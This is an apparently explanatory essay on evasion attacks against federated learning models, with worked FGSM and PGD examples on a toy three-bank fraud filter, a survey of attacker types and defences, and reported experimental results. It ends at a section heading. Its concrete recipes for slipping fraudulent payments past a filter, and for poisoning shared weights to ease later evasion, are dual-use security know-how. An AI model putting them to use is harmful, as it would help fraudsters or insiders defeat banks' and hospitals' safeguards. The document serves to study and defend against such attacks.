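# Evasion attacks on federated learning models: who can mount them, how exposed the models are, and what is at stake for hospitals and banks

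## Background: federated learning and adversarial examples

Federated learning lets several data holders train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting parameters to a coordinating server. The server combines them into a shared model and returns it, and the cycle repeats. Researchers at Google coined the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, because the photographs and messages on a phone are good training data but too private to upload. Organisations with confidential records soon became interested for the same reason. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) listed applications in reinsurance, drug discovery, health records and medical data. *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (AEPD, 2025) announced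 a joint report by the Spanish and European data protection authorities on federated learning as a way to develop AI that better respects personal data.

A person who submits an input to a trained model, federated or not, can often get a wrong output by changing the input slightly. For example, a slightly altered payment may pass a fraud filter that would otherwise have stopped it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Using one against a finished model is an evasion attack, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training itself. Federated learning matters for evasion because it normally gives every participant a copy of the model, which is the most useful thing to have when crafting adversarial examples.

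### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging (FedAvg), still one of the most common training algorithms in the field. It treats the model as a list of numbers, the weights $w$. One round runs like this:

1. The server chooses the participants for the round and sends each of them the current global weights.
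2. Participant $k$ starts from those weights and trains on its own $n_k$ records by gradient descent: it works out how the model's error changes with each weight, moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. It ends with local weights $w_k$.
3. The participant sends $w_k$ to the server. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the local weights, giving each participant a share in proportion to its number of records:

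$$w = \sum_k p_k w_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{n}, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k$$

The new $w$ is the starting point for the next round.

Take three banks that train a fraud filter together. The filter looks at two features of a transaction, both scaled to run from 0 to 1: say, how large the payment is for this customer, and how much history the customer has with the payee. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and flags the transaction if the score is above zero. The banks hold 100, 300 and 600 records, so their shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After local training their weights are (1, -1), (2, -1) and (1.5, -2). The server computes

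$$w = 0.1\,(1,-1) + 0.3\,(2,-1) + 0.6\,(1.5,-2) = (1.6,\,-1.6)$$

and sends (1.6, -1.6) to all three at the start of the next round. Large payments raise the score and a long history lowers it, as one would hope.

Averaging the weights of neural networks can fail badly. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on 600 images each. The average was a poor model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg starts all participants from the same weights in each round, which is why averaging works.

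If each participant in federated learning takes only one gradient step on all its data before averaging, the result is exactly the step that a central trainer would have taken on the pooled data. Longer local training breaks that equality, but it cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments. A federated model therefore approximates the model that pooled data would have produced. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines a federated method as having "δ-accuracy loss" if its accuracy differs from that of the pooled model by less than δ. This definition covers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and two models that agree closely on those can still differ on inputs that someone has deliberately altered.

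A participant receives the complete global weights at the start of every round it joins, which is the important detail for evasion. Yang and colleagues note that all participants hold all the parameters when training ends. A participant never receives the others' records, and under FedAvg the server does not pass on their individual local weights.

Encryption does not necessarily change this. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) describes the use of homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted updates without reading them. The server returns the encrypted result and each participant decrypts it locally, so the participants still have a readable model. Some deployments do keep the model from the people whose devices train it. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) gives the example of Gboard,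 Google's phone keyboard, where training happens inside an app and a user would have to break into the app or its encrypted traffic to extract the weights. That obstacle comes from the software around the algorithm, so a federation of hospitals or banks would have to build it.

### Silos, devices and the division of the data

Gboard is an example of cross-device federated learning, in which the participants are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues say that up to ten billion devices could participate. A typical application selects between 50 and 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Any one device will probably take part only once, and five per cent or more of those selected drop out before they finish.

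Cross-silo federated learning involves organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, which the server can identify and address individually. Huang and colleagues expect each organisation to take part in the entire training process, so a bank in such a federation would receive the global model in every round. According to Avent and colleagues, the finished model often goes only to those who helped train it. Under that arrangement, the weights are shared with every member but not released publicly.

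How the data are divided among participants also matters. In Yang and colleagues' example of *horizontal* federation, two regional banks have few customers in common, but they are in the same business and record the same features about each customer. Both banks can therefore train the same model, and FedAvg applies directly. The three-bank fraud filter is also horizontal.

In *vertical* federation, the participants hold different information about the same people. Yang and colleagues imagine a bank and an online retailer in one city, where most residents are customers of both. The bank has their income, spending and credit rating, and the retailer has their browsing and purchases. During training the two exchange intermediate results, usually under encryption. Each ends up with only the weights for its own features, so they have to cooperate again for each prediction. A dishonest participant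 therefore knows only part of the model. If one company held the first feature of the fraud filter and another the second, each would know one of the two weights and could work out only its own half of the alteration described below. Most of the rest of this section assumes horizontal federation, where each participant has all the features and weights.

### Crafting an adversarial example

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the weights of a trained model (the same object as $w$ above). The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the model's output is; training makes it small. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the loss as large as possible:

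$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

The number $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, limits how much the attacker can change an input. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because anyone could turn a fraudulent transaction into a legitimate one by changing all of its details.

The changes a given budget allows depend on how one measures the size of $\delta$. Under the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, no single feature may change by more than $\epsilon$. Li and colleagues used this norm on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with a budget of 8/255, or 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Under the Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, the limit applies to the total length of the change. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) used this norm in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, with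 a budget of 4.5 on the same photographs. The two budgets cannot be compared directly because they use different norms.

The mathematics of adversarial examples carries over from images to transactions more easily than the budget, which limits how much an attacker may change an input. For images the budget has a natural meaning, because a small enough change is invisible. Payments have no such threshold, so the budget must reflect which features a fraudster can alter, by how much and at what cost, and it must rule out combinations of values that cannot occur.

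Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each feature of the input. FGSM uses only the sign of each component and moves every feature by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient calculation, a routine operation in training software. For a linear model with the usual logistic loss, such as the banks' filter, the result is the most damaging change allowed under the maximum norm. For a neural network, it is an approximation of that change.

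Suppose a fraudulent transaction has features (0.6, 0.5). The global model gives it a score of 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.16, and the bank flags it because the score is above zero. The label "fraud" is correct, so raising the loss means lowering the score. The first weight is positive and the second negative, so FGSM lowers the first feature and raises the second. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the transaction becomes (0.5, 0.6), which represents a slightly smaller payment to a slightly more familiar payee. Its score is now −0.16, so the bank no longer flags it.

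The score fell by 0.32, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 3.2). Any budget above 0.05 would have been enough. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this sum the main reason adversarial examples exist. If a model has $n$ features with an average absolute weight of $m$, the attacker can shift its score by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of features even if each one changes by the same amount. With 100 features weighted like the two in the example, a budget of 0.002 would lower the score by the same 0.32. In their test, a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% after FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That is a large budget, though people can still read the digits.

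Neural networks are not linear, and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, and $\Pi$ is a projection that moves the input back to the nearest permitted point if a step overshoots. On the banks' filter with $\alpha = 0.04$, the transaction goes from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.56, 0.54), which scores 0.032, and then to (0.52, 0.58), which scores -0.096. The third step would reach (0.48, 0.62), which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to (0.5, 0.6). PGD gains nothing over FGSM here because the gradient of a linear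 model points the same way everywhere. On a neural network, the gradient's direction changes as the input moves, and PGD recomputes it at each step.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. PGD has since become the usual test of robustness. Their evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images.

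The same paper states the goal of the best-known defence, adversarial training, as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the permitted change to each training input that increases the loss most, and the outer part finds weights that keep the loss small despite that change. The banks would then train on (0.5, 0.6) with the label "fraud" as well as on the transactions they have seen.

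### Access, surrogates and transfer

Both methods need the gradient, which depends on the model's weights. Researchers therefore classify attackers by what they know about the target model. A white-box attacker knows all the weights, a grey-box attacker knows some of them or knows a closely related model, and a black-box attacker knows none of them.

Kim and colleagues applied this scale to federated learning. Under FedAvg, every participant has the same model, so a malicious participant is a white-box attacker and can run PGD directly on the victim's weights. In personalised federated learning, each participant has its own variant of the shared model, so a malicious participant has grey-box knowledge of the others' models. An outsider is a black-box attacker in either case.

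Definitions of these terms vary. In its general definitions, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes the training data in white-box knowledge and classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as grey-box. By that rule, a dishonest bank would be a grey-box attacker, since it holds the global weights but only its own records. The difference is only in the label, because the FGSM and PGD formulas do not use training data, and NIST's own account of white-box evasion requires only the architecture and the parameters.

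A black-box attacker has two options. One is to query the target and observe its outputs. If the fraud filter returned its scores, an outsider could submit (0.6, 0.5), (0.7, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6), receive 0.16, 0.32 and 0, and calculate both weights from the differences. Attacking a real model takes more queries, and a system that returns only "flagged" or "passed" reveals less per query. But NIST reports that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

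The other way requires no contact with the target until the attack itself. The attacker trains or obtains a different model, called the surrogate, crafts an adversarial example against it, and submits that example to the target. If the example also fools the target, it has *transferred*.

The first bank could have mounted the same attack even if it had kept only its own local weights, (1, -1), and had never seen the global ones. FGSM on the local weights also lowers the first feature and raises the second, producing the same altered transaction, (0.5, 0.6), which the global model passes. The local weights differ from the global weights, (1.6, -1.6), but they have the same signs, and FGSM uses only the signs. Either of the other banks could have done the same with its own local weights.

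An outsider whose surrogate has weights (1, 1) would use FGSM to lower both features, giving (0.5, 0.4). The global model still scores this at 0.16, and the bank flags it. A larger budget would not help, because the attack lowers both features by the same amount and the global score depends only on the difference between them.

Goodfellow and colleagues state that, in general, the direction of the change must have a positive dot product with the gradient of the target's loss, and $\epsilon$ must be large enough. The first bank's direction meets this condition, but the outsider's gives a dot product of zero. The example puts the outsider at a disadvantage by assuming a surrogate that treats a long history with a payee as suspicious. A surrogate with weights (1, -0.2) would be a poor estimate of the global model but would still have produced (0.5, 0.6).

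Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained by different people on different data agree to this extent because models that generalise on the same task arrive at similar weights. They tested this on adversarial digits made for a deep network. When a linear classifier also misclassified a digit, it gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a third kind of model, built to respond only near familiar inputs. They concluded that shared linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

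The same attack can look stronger or weaker depending on which inputs the measure of transfer counts. Li and colleagues' transfer rate starts from inputs that both models classify correctly, keeps those whose altered versions fool the surrogate, and reports the share of them that also fool the target. The first bank's transaction counts as a success because its local score goes from 0.1 to -0.1 and it also fools the global model. The outsider's transaction is not counted, because the surrogate's score only drops from 1.1 to 0.9 and the surrogate still classifies it as fraud. With a budget of 0.6, it would count as a failure, because it would fool the surrogate but not the global model. The transaction altered using the surrogate (1, -0.2) gets past the global model, but the transfer rate leaves it out because it does not fool the surrogate. Kim and colleagues, who measured transfer between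 participants, instead reported the victim's accuracy on all the altered inputs, including those the victim would have misclassified anyway.

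## What counts as an evasion attack, and who can mount one

An attack counts as evasion if it happens when the model makes a prediction, aims at a wrong answer on a particular input, and works only by altering that input. For example, a fraudster might change a payment from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.6) to get it past the three banks' filter. This alters one transaction but leaves the training records, the weights and the software unchanged.

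An evasion attack can happen before training ends. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* that participants can use a federated model before it has converged, so an adversary can attack the model between training rounds.

### Evasion and its neighbours in the NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to disrupt the service (an availability attack), make the model give wrong answers (an integrity attack) or learn something confidential (a privacy attack). Evasion is an integrity attack on a deployed model, and it requires control over an input at prediction time.

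Related attacks interfere with training. A bank that relabels some of its past fraudulent payments as legitimate before training commits data poisoning. A bank that sends the server made-up weights commits model poisoning, which is most common in federated learning because participants submit weights directly. A bank plants a backdoor if it trains the filter to pass any payment that carries a certain mark, the trigger, and to treat all other payments normally.

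A privacy attack can succeed even when all the model's answers are correct. The attacker may want to find out whether a certain customer's records were in the training data (membership inference), or to reconstruct the weights by querying the model (model extraction). Vassilev and colleagues say model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who has the weights can then mount a white-box evasion attack. A dishonest participant in FedAvg already has the weights and doesn't need to extract them.

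Whether an attack counts as evasion depends on its goal as well as its timing. In an energy-latency attack, an attacker submits inputs that make the model use as much time or power as possible. The inputs arrive at prediction time, as in evasion, but NIST classes it as an availability attack because the aim is to slow the service down.

Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, note that people sometimes mistake evasion for data poisoning because both involve manipulated data. Their own review shows how easy it is to confuse types of attack. They discuss three defences against evasion, but their results for one of them include how well that defence stops an attacker from reconstructing labels, which is a privacy attack.

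The definition of an evasion attack doesn't require gradients, and the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe are much cruder than FGSM. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images.

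A blurred logo on a phishing page is clearly an altered input. A photograph of another person is a borderline case, because the impostor has replaced the input rather than slightly changed it. Experiments on federated learning, such as Kim and colleagues', use computed alterations, so they don't measure how well cruder ones would work.

### Hard cases

A backdoor counts as poisoning, although at prediction time it looks just like evasion, because someone alters an input and the model gets it wrong. An attack is evasion if the same alteration would also have worked on a model that nobody had tampered with. The payment (0.5, 0.6) meets this test because it gets past a filter that all three banks trained honestly. A backdoor's trigger does nothing until somebody has trained the model to respond to it.

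Vassilev and colleagues instead base the distinction on what the attacker can control. They state that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at prediction time. But some backdoors work without any change to the input. If an attacker trains an image classifier to label every green car as a bird, any ordinary photograph of a green car triggers the backdoor.

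Most backdoors in federated models fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Evasion exploits a weakness that comes from ordinary training, so attackers don't have to keep taking part to maintain it.

Attackers can also use adversarial examples as training data. *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (Wang, Sahay and Brinton, 2023) simulated ten devices that jointly learned to recognise types of radio signal. After 25 rounds, three of the devices began altering their own training signals with a version of FGSM and training on them with the correct labels. This reduced the global model's final accuracy by more than 31% when all the devices had similar data, and by more than 17% when each had only three of the ten signal types. With similar data, a single dishonest device reduced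 it by 11%.

This is a poisoning attack that uses the mathematics of evasion, since the devices interfere with training and the resulting errors occur on ordinary signals. Wang and colleagues call it model poisoning, but NIST's term data poisoning fits better, because the devices compute their weights in the normal way from doctored data. The method lets a device multiply its weights by a constant before sending them, which would be model poisoning, but in the experiments that constant was 1, which leaves the weights unchanged.

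The dishonest devices use adversarial training, which is normally a defence against evasion. Training on heavily altered inputs can make a model worse at unaltered ones, and Wang and colleagues exploit this side effect. A server that found a participant training on FGSM examples could not determine from that alone whether the participant was attacking the model or protecting it.

A participant can also tamper with training to make later evasion easier. Suppose the first bank reports weights of (1, -4) instead of (1, -1). The average becomes (1.6, -1.9), and the fraudulent payment (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.01 instead of 0.16. The filter still flags it, so a test on this payment would not reveal the tampering. But the fraudster now needs a budget of only about 0.003 instead of 0.05. If the federation used adversarial training, the bank could send updates that undo the robustness the others have built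 up. Either way, the attack is model poisoning followed by evasion. The defender has to deal with both, because in this example catching the false weights would only bring the necessary budget back to 0.05.

Evasion can turn into poisoning without anyone planning it. If an altered payment gets past the fraud model and no customer disputes it, the bank may record it as legitimate and train on it in the next round.

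### Why defences during training miss the attack

The usual defences in federated learning check for misbehaviour during training, but an attacker who plans evasion has no reason to misbehave then. Kim and colleagues note that such an attacker can compute the alteration to an input entirely on its own machines once training is over. Li and colleagues consider participants who train honestly and turn hostile later.

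Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose the first bank tries to sabotage the filter by sending (-50, 50). The weighted average becomes (-3.5, 3.5), so the filter treats large payments to strangers as safe. If the server takes the median of each weight instead, it gets (1.5, -1), and the attack fails. If the bank sends its honest weights, (1, -1), the median is again (1.5, -1). The server returns it to all three banks, so the first bank can work out that a budget just above 0.16 will get the payment through.

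Update screening has the same weakness. The well-known method Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours and ignores the outliers. Li and colleagues observe that a participant who trains honestly sends nothing hostile for it to detect. Screening could even exclude an honest bank with unusual customers and keep a bank that plans to attack.

Secure aggregation protects participants' data from the server by letting it learn the sum of their updates without seeing any single one. It does not address evasion, because the sum still yields the global model and the participants still receive it. Hiding the individual updates also makes poisoning harder to detect.

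Evasion also needs fewer attackers than poisoning, since one is enough however many participants there are. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, object that studies of poisoning often assume attackers control 10% to 25% of participants, which in an application like Gboard could mean more than 10 million users. The difference is smaller among institutions, since one hospital in a federation of ten is already 10% of participants.

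An evasion attack leaves the victim no trace except the altered input. A hospital or bank could try to screen its inputs, but Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that resists them.

### The attackers and what they know

Kim and colleagues divide attackers into two groups. An internal attacker takes part in the federation or has taken over a participant's model. An external attacker does not take part and has to train a substitute. What each knows about the victim's model depends on how the participants train:

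| | Local training only | One shared model (FedAvg) | Personalised models (FedEM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal attacker | Black-box | White-box | Grey-box |
| External attacker | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |

When participants each train alone, they learn nothing about each other's models. FedEM is one of several personalised federated learning methods. Kim and colleagues expected a trade-off, because sharing more makes the models more accurate but also gives an attacker more information. Their measurements on image and news data broadly supported this.

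Other researchers label the same positions differently. Xiong and colleagues call a malicious participant a black-box attacker because the victim's model may differ from the attacker's. Yet they study FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that adds a penalty to each participant's training loss:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|w - w^t\|^2$$

Here $w^t$ is the current global model, and the penalty grows as a participant's weights $w$ move away from it. The penalty therefore keeps the victim's weights close to $w^t$, which the attacker has also received. On Kim and colleagues' scale, this attacker has grey-box knowledge.

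The two groups also leave out some differences that matter in practice. A fuller list has at least six kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Capability | Route to the victim's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current participant | Make another member's model fail, for profit or sabotage | Current global weights, feature definitions, own records | White-box attacks offline, with unlimited attempts | Has to send the victim a message, payment or file |
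| Former participant | The same | Weights from its last round, own records | White-box attacks on an old copy | The same, perhaps with fewer dealings with the victim |
| Participant barred from reading the weights | The same | Own records, feature definitions, perhaps the model's answers | A surrogate trained on its own records; perhaps queries | The same as a current participant |
| Coordinating server | Sabotage, or fraud by someone on its staff | Global weights, often each local model too | White-box attacks; can also tamper with training | Usually none |
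| Outsider with queries | Get its own input past the model | Scores or labels, sometimes explanations | Estimates the gradient, or trains a surrogate on the answers | The input it submits anyway |
| Outsider with only a surrogate | The same | The task, and public or stolen data | Crafts examples and relies on transfer | The input it submits anyway |

Both kinds of outsider can attempt evasion, so Nguyen and colleagues' list of possible attackers, which includes only clients, is too narrow. Outsiders often have the easiest route to the victim. A bank's customers, for example, submit payments every day. The participants and the server know more but may have no normal way to submit an input to another member's model.

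An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The two are the same for a fraud filter that has only two possible answers, but a radiology model may distinguish a dozen findings, and an attacker may care which one it reports. Kim and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

**A current participant** has the model's weights. An employee who copies the model file or an intruder who steals it has the same weights, so an attacker can have this access even if the participating organisation is honest.

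**A former participant** holds a copy that goes out of date as the others keep training. Xiong and colleagues, who include previous participants among their attackers, give a way to think about this. They measure transfer by how much the loss on an adversarial example $x'$ differs between the attacker's weights $w_A$ and the victim's weights $w_V$. If the loss can change by at most a constant $\iota$ times the change in the weights, then

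$$|L(w_A, x', y) - L(w_V, x', y)| \le \iota\,\|w_A - w_V\|$$

If the loss is high on the attacker's copy and its weights are close to those of the victim's model, the loss must be high on the victim's model too. For a deep network, $\iota$ may be so large that the bound has little practical use.

Suppose the first bank leaves with a copy of the filter's weights, (1.6, -1.6), and the other banks keep training it. If the weights move to (1.8, -1.7), the altered payment (0.5, 0.6) scores -0.12 and still passes. If they move to (2, -1.5), the payment scores 0.10 and the filter flags it. In the second case, the old copy still shows the right direction in which to change the payment, but the former member needs a budget of about 0.13 and has no way of knowing that.

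Li and colleagues study an attacker who is **a participant barred from reading the weights**. The attacker trains a surrogate model on its own records, which are part of the target's training data, and relies on inputs that fool the surrogate also fooling the target. In their image experiments, a small share of the participants' data was often enough.

Such a participant also knows how the federation turns raw records into features, while an outsider would have to guess the features. Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge of the features as an important assumption in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where developers often extract features before they train a model.

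**The coordinating server** can have access to more information than any participant. According to Abad and colleagues, it has access to each client's weights, so it may be able to obtain even personalised models if participants send them in full. Secure aggregation reduces this access. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) assumes a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the combined update, which is all it sees. The server can still obtain a shared global model from that update. With the homomorphic encryption that Huang and colleagues describe, it could not read even the combined update.

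**An outsider with queries** learns more from some systems than from others. In the same 2026 paper, the outsider receives the probability of each label and, in some scenarios, an explanation of which groups of features mattered. Explanations can help an attacker. If the banks' filter reported how much each feature contributed to a score, it would return 0.96 and -0.80 for (0.6, 0.5), and the attacker could divide these by the feature values to get both weights from a single query. Explanations for groups of features in a neural network would reveal much less, but they could still suggest which details to change.

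A federation can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around both. An outsider might also intercept the traffic between the server and the participants. If that traffic is not encrypted, the outsider obtains the weights and is no longer limited to black-box attacks.

**An outsider with only a surrogate** gets no feedback before the attack, but a finding in Vassilev and colleagues' review suggests that this is less of a handicap than it seems. Researchers have constructed "universal" perturbations, single alterations that cause errors when added to most images, and these work across different network designs.

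### The argument for concern, premise by premise

The argument that federated learning gives evasion attackers a dangerous opening rests on four premises:

1. Participants receive the model's weights.
2. The weights give them the gradients they need to craft adversarial examples.
3. An attacker can place such an example before another participant's model.
4. The alteration survives whatever the victim's system does to the input before the model receives it.

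The first two describe what an attacker gains by joining a federation, but the last two apply equally to a model that one organisation trained alone, and federated learning usually doesn't make them more likely. Someone could therefore accept that participants have a large advantage over outsiders and still doubt that participants could carry out an attack.

**Participants receive the weights.** The main objection to this is Li and colleagues' Gboard example, in which the provider seals the model inside an app. They consider extracting it much harder than attacking with a surrogate. An attacker who did extract the model from a phone might also get only an old copy, since a device usually joins few rounds.

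The objection is weaker for hospitals and banks, because they join nearly every round and normally run the finished model on their own computers. They could run it inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor whose contents the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read, but enclaves can leak information through side channels such as timing. Even a perfect enclave would have to let the member query the model. A bank could then submit thousands of invented payments to the filter on its own premises without any other organisation being able to notice. Using an enclave therefore turns a white-box attacker into a black-box attacker with plenty of queries, unless the federation also limits or monitors those queries.

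Anyone who has the weights of a model trained with FedAvg can almost certainly compute its gradients, because FedAvg trains by gradient descent, and software that computes gradients for the weights can usually compute them for the inputs too. Some defences try to make the gradients useless to an attacker, but Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers defeated several of these by substituting an approximation of the gradient. Decision trees, which are common in finance, have no useful gradient and need other federated algorithms, but a participant can still run query-based attacks on its own copy.

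A better objection is that the attacker's gradients may not match the system in use. A hospital may have adjusted the shared model to its own patients, which leaves the attacker with grey-box knowledge. The model may also be just one part of a larger process. The phishing detector in Vassilev and colleagues' example combines several models and passes uncertain cases to human analysts, so even an attacker who can always fool one model may not get past the detector.

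**The attacker can reach the victim's model.** In the standard example, from Kim and colleagues, the participants share a spam filter, and a malicious one uses its copy to write messages that get past everyone else's. Reaching the victim is easy here because anyone can send an email. In Xiong and colleagues' scenario, the attacker spreads the adversarial examples widely or sends them to the victim, and the attack takes effect when the victim uses them as inputs. They assume this would happen but don't show how.

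A hospital's model mostly reads scans from the hospital's own machines. To attack it, another hospital would have to send an altered scan, perhaps with a patient transfer, or break into the image archive. An intruder with that much access might find it simpler to change the diagnosis in the patient's file. Banks are more exposed, since anyone with an account can submit a payment. But customers do not normally have the model's weights, and the member banks that have them do not normally make fraudulent payments through their competitors. The most plausible attack may therefore involve two parties, such as a bank employee who leaks the model and a fraud ring that uses it. In vertical federation, an attacker has much less need for a partner, because each participant routinely supplies part of the input.

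The premise requires only that someone who has the weights, or is working with someone who does, can get an input to the victim. Whether known institutions would want to attack one another is a separate question.

**The alteration survives.** If the victim's software resizes, compresses or crops an image, it may remove part of a change that is only a few brightness steps per pixel. If the image is printed, the change also has to survive the camera, the lighting and the angle. Attackers can plan for this by searching for one alteration that works across many simulated distortions. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and stickers that misled a classifier of road signs. These changes were visible, which may be acceptable on a road sign, but visible changes would stand out on a chest X-ray. A participant has an advantage over an outsider if the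 federation standardises its preprocessing, because the participant can run the same steps on its own computers and check whether an alteration survives them.

For transactions, the difficulty is finding real actions that result in the feature values the attack produces. Two network security studies cited by Vassilev and colleagues found that methods designed for images produce infeasible examples when the data are constrained in this way, although methods that account for the constraints can succeed. In the banks' filter, the fraudster can reduce the size of the payment by typing a smaller number, but raising the history with the payee from 0.5 to 0.6 might take several earlier payments to the same account, each of which would also have to get past the filter.

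## What a participant gains from holding the model

An outsider can train a surrogate model and hope that its adversarial examples transfer, so a participant's advantage is only how much more successful attacks become with the real model's weights. Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this difference by attacking the same models from both positions. A first version of the paper, *pFedDef* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), has slightly different settings and figures, but it includes some comparisons that help explain the published results.

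### Attacks from inside and outside

Kim and colleagues simulated 40 participants and used three main datasets: CIFAR-10, CelebA and Fake News. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the model had to tell whether each person was smiling, was male, wore glasses and wore a hat, which gives 16 possible combinations. Fake News consists of news articles labelled genuine or fake. The data were non-IID, meaning that their distribution differed between participants. For CIFAR-10, the researchers divided the ten labels into three groups and gave each participant a random mixture of the groups.

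The internal attacker took inputs from its own test data, altered them with ten steps of PGD on its own model, and passed them to another participant. The step size was 0.01 and the Euclidean budget 4.5. The external attacker used a surrogate trained outside the federation. The victims' robust accuracy was as follows:

| Model under attack | Internal attacker | External attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shared model | 0.00 | 0.02 |
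| CelebA, shared model | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Fake News, shared model | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, shared model with adversarial training | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, personalised models with adversarial training (pFedDef) | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Without a defence, the shared CIFAR-10 model classified 93% of unaltered images correctly. The outsider's attack cut that to 2% and the participant's cut it to zero. Having the weights lowered accuracy by only two more percentage points because the outsider's attack already succeeded almost every time. The difference was larger on the other two datasets, at 13 points on CelebA and 25 on Fake News.

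The Fake News result is the hardest to carry over to a real attack. BERT, a language model, turned each article into a list of numbers, and the classifier took only that list as input. The attack altered the numbers, and there may be no article that BERT would turn into the altered list.

How large the budget of 4.5 is depends on how the images are scaled. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change every one of them by 0.08, about 21 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The common maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows a total length of at most 1.74, so 4.5 would be very large. But training software often rescales images so that the numbers have a standard deviation of about one, and then 4.5 corresponds to a length of only about 1.1 on the original scale. Kim and colleagues' other measurements fit rescaled images better, because they put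 the decision boundaries of separately trained models 40 to 50 apart on average, while an all-black image and an all-white one are only 55 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

The participant's perfect score probably doesn't depend on which reading is right, since other researchers have brought undefended federated models below 1% accuracy with a budget of 8/255. The outsider's score might depend on it, because a large budget makes up for a poorly chosen direction, which is the outsider's main handicap. A smaller budget could therefore have left a wider gap between the two attackers.

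### Why adversarial training widens the gap

Adversarial training raised the shared CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy (the share of altered images it classifies correctly) from 0.02 to 0.77 against the outsider, but only from 0.00 to 0.30 against the participant. The first version of the study has the same pattern, with 0.69 against the outsider and 0.26 against the participant.

A likely reason is that adversarial training removes the weaknesses that most models share. PGD finds these first, and the model learns to resist attacks that exploit them. An outsider's surrogate still has them, so alterations made with it no longer work on the hardened model. The hardened model still has weaknesses specific to its weights, which a participant can find by running PGD on it. An outsider could also harden the surrogate, which might reduce the participant's advantage.

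A federation that tested its hardened model only with attacks from outside would see 0.77 and could easily think it had solved the problem.

### Models that differ between participants

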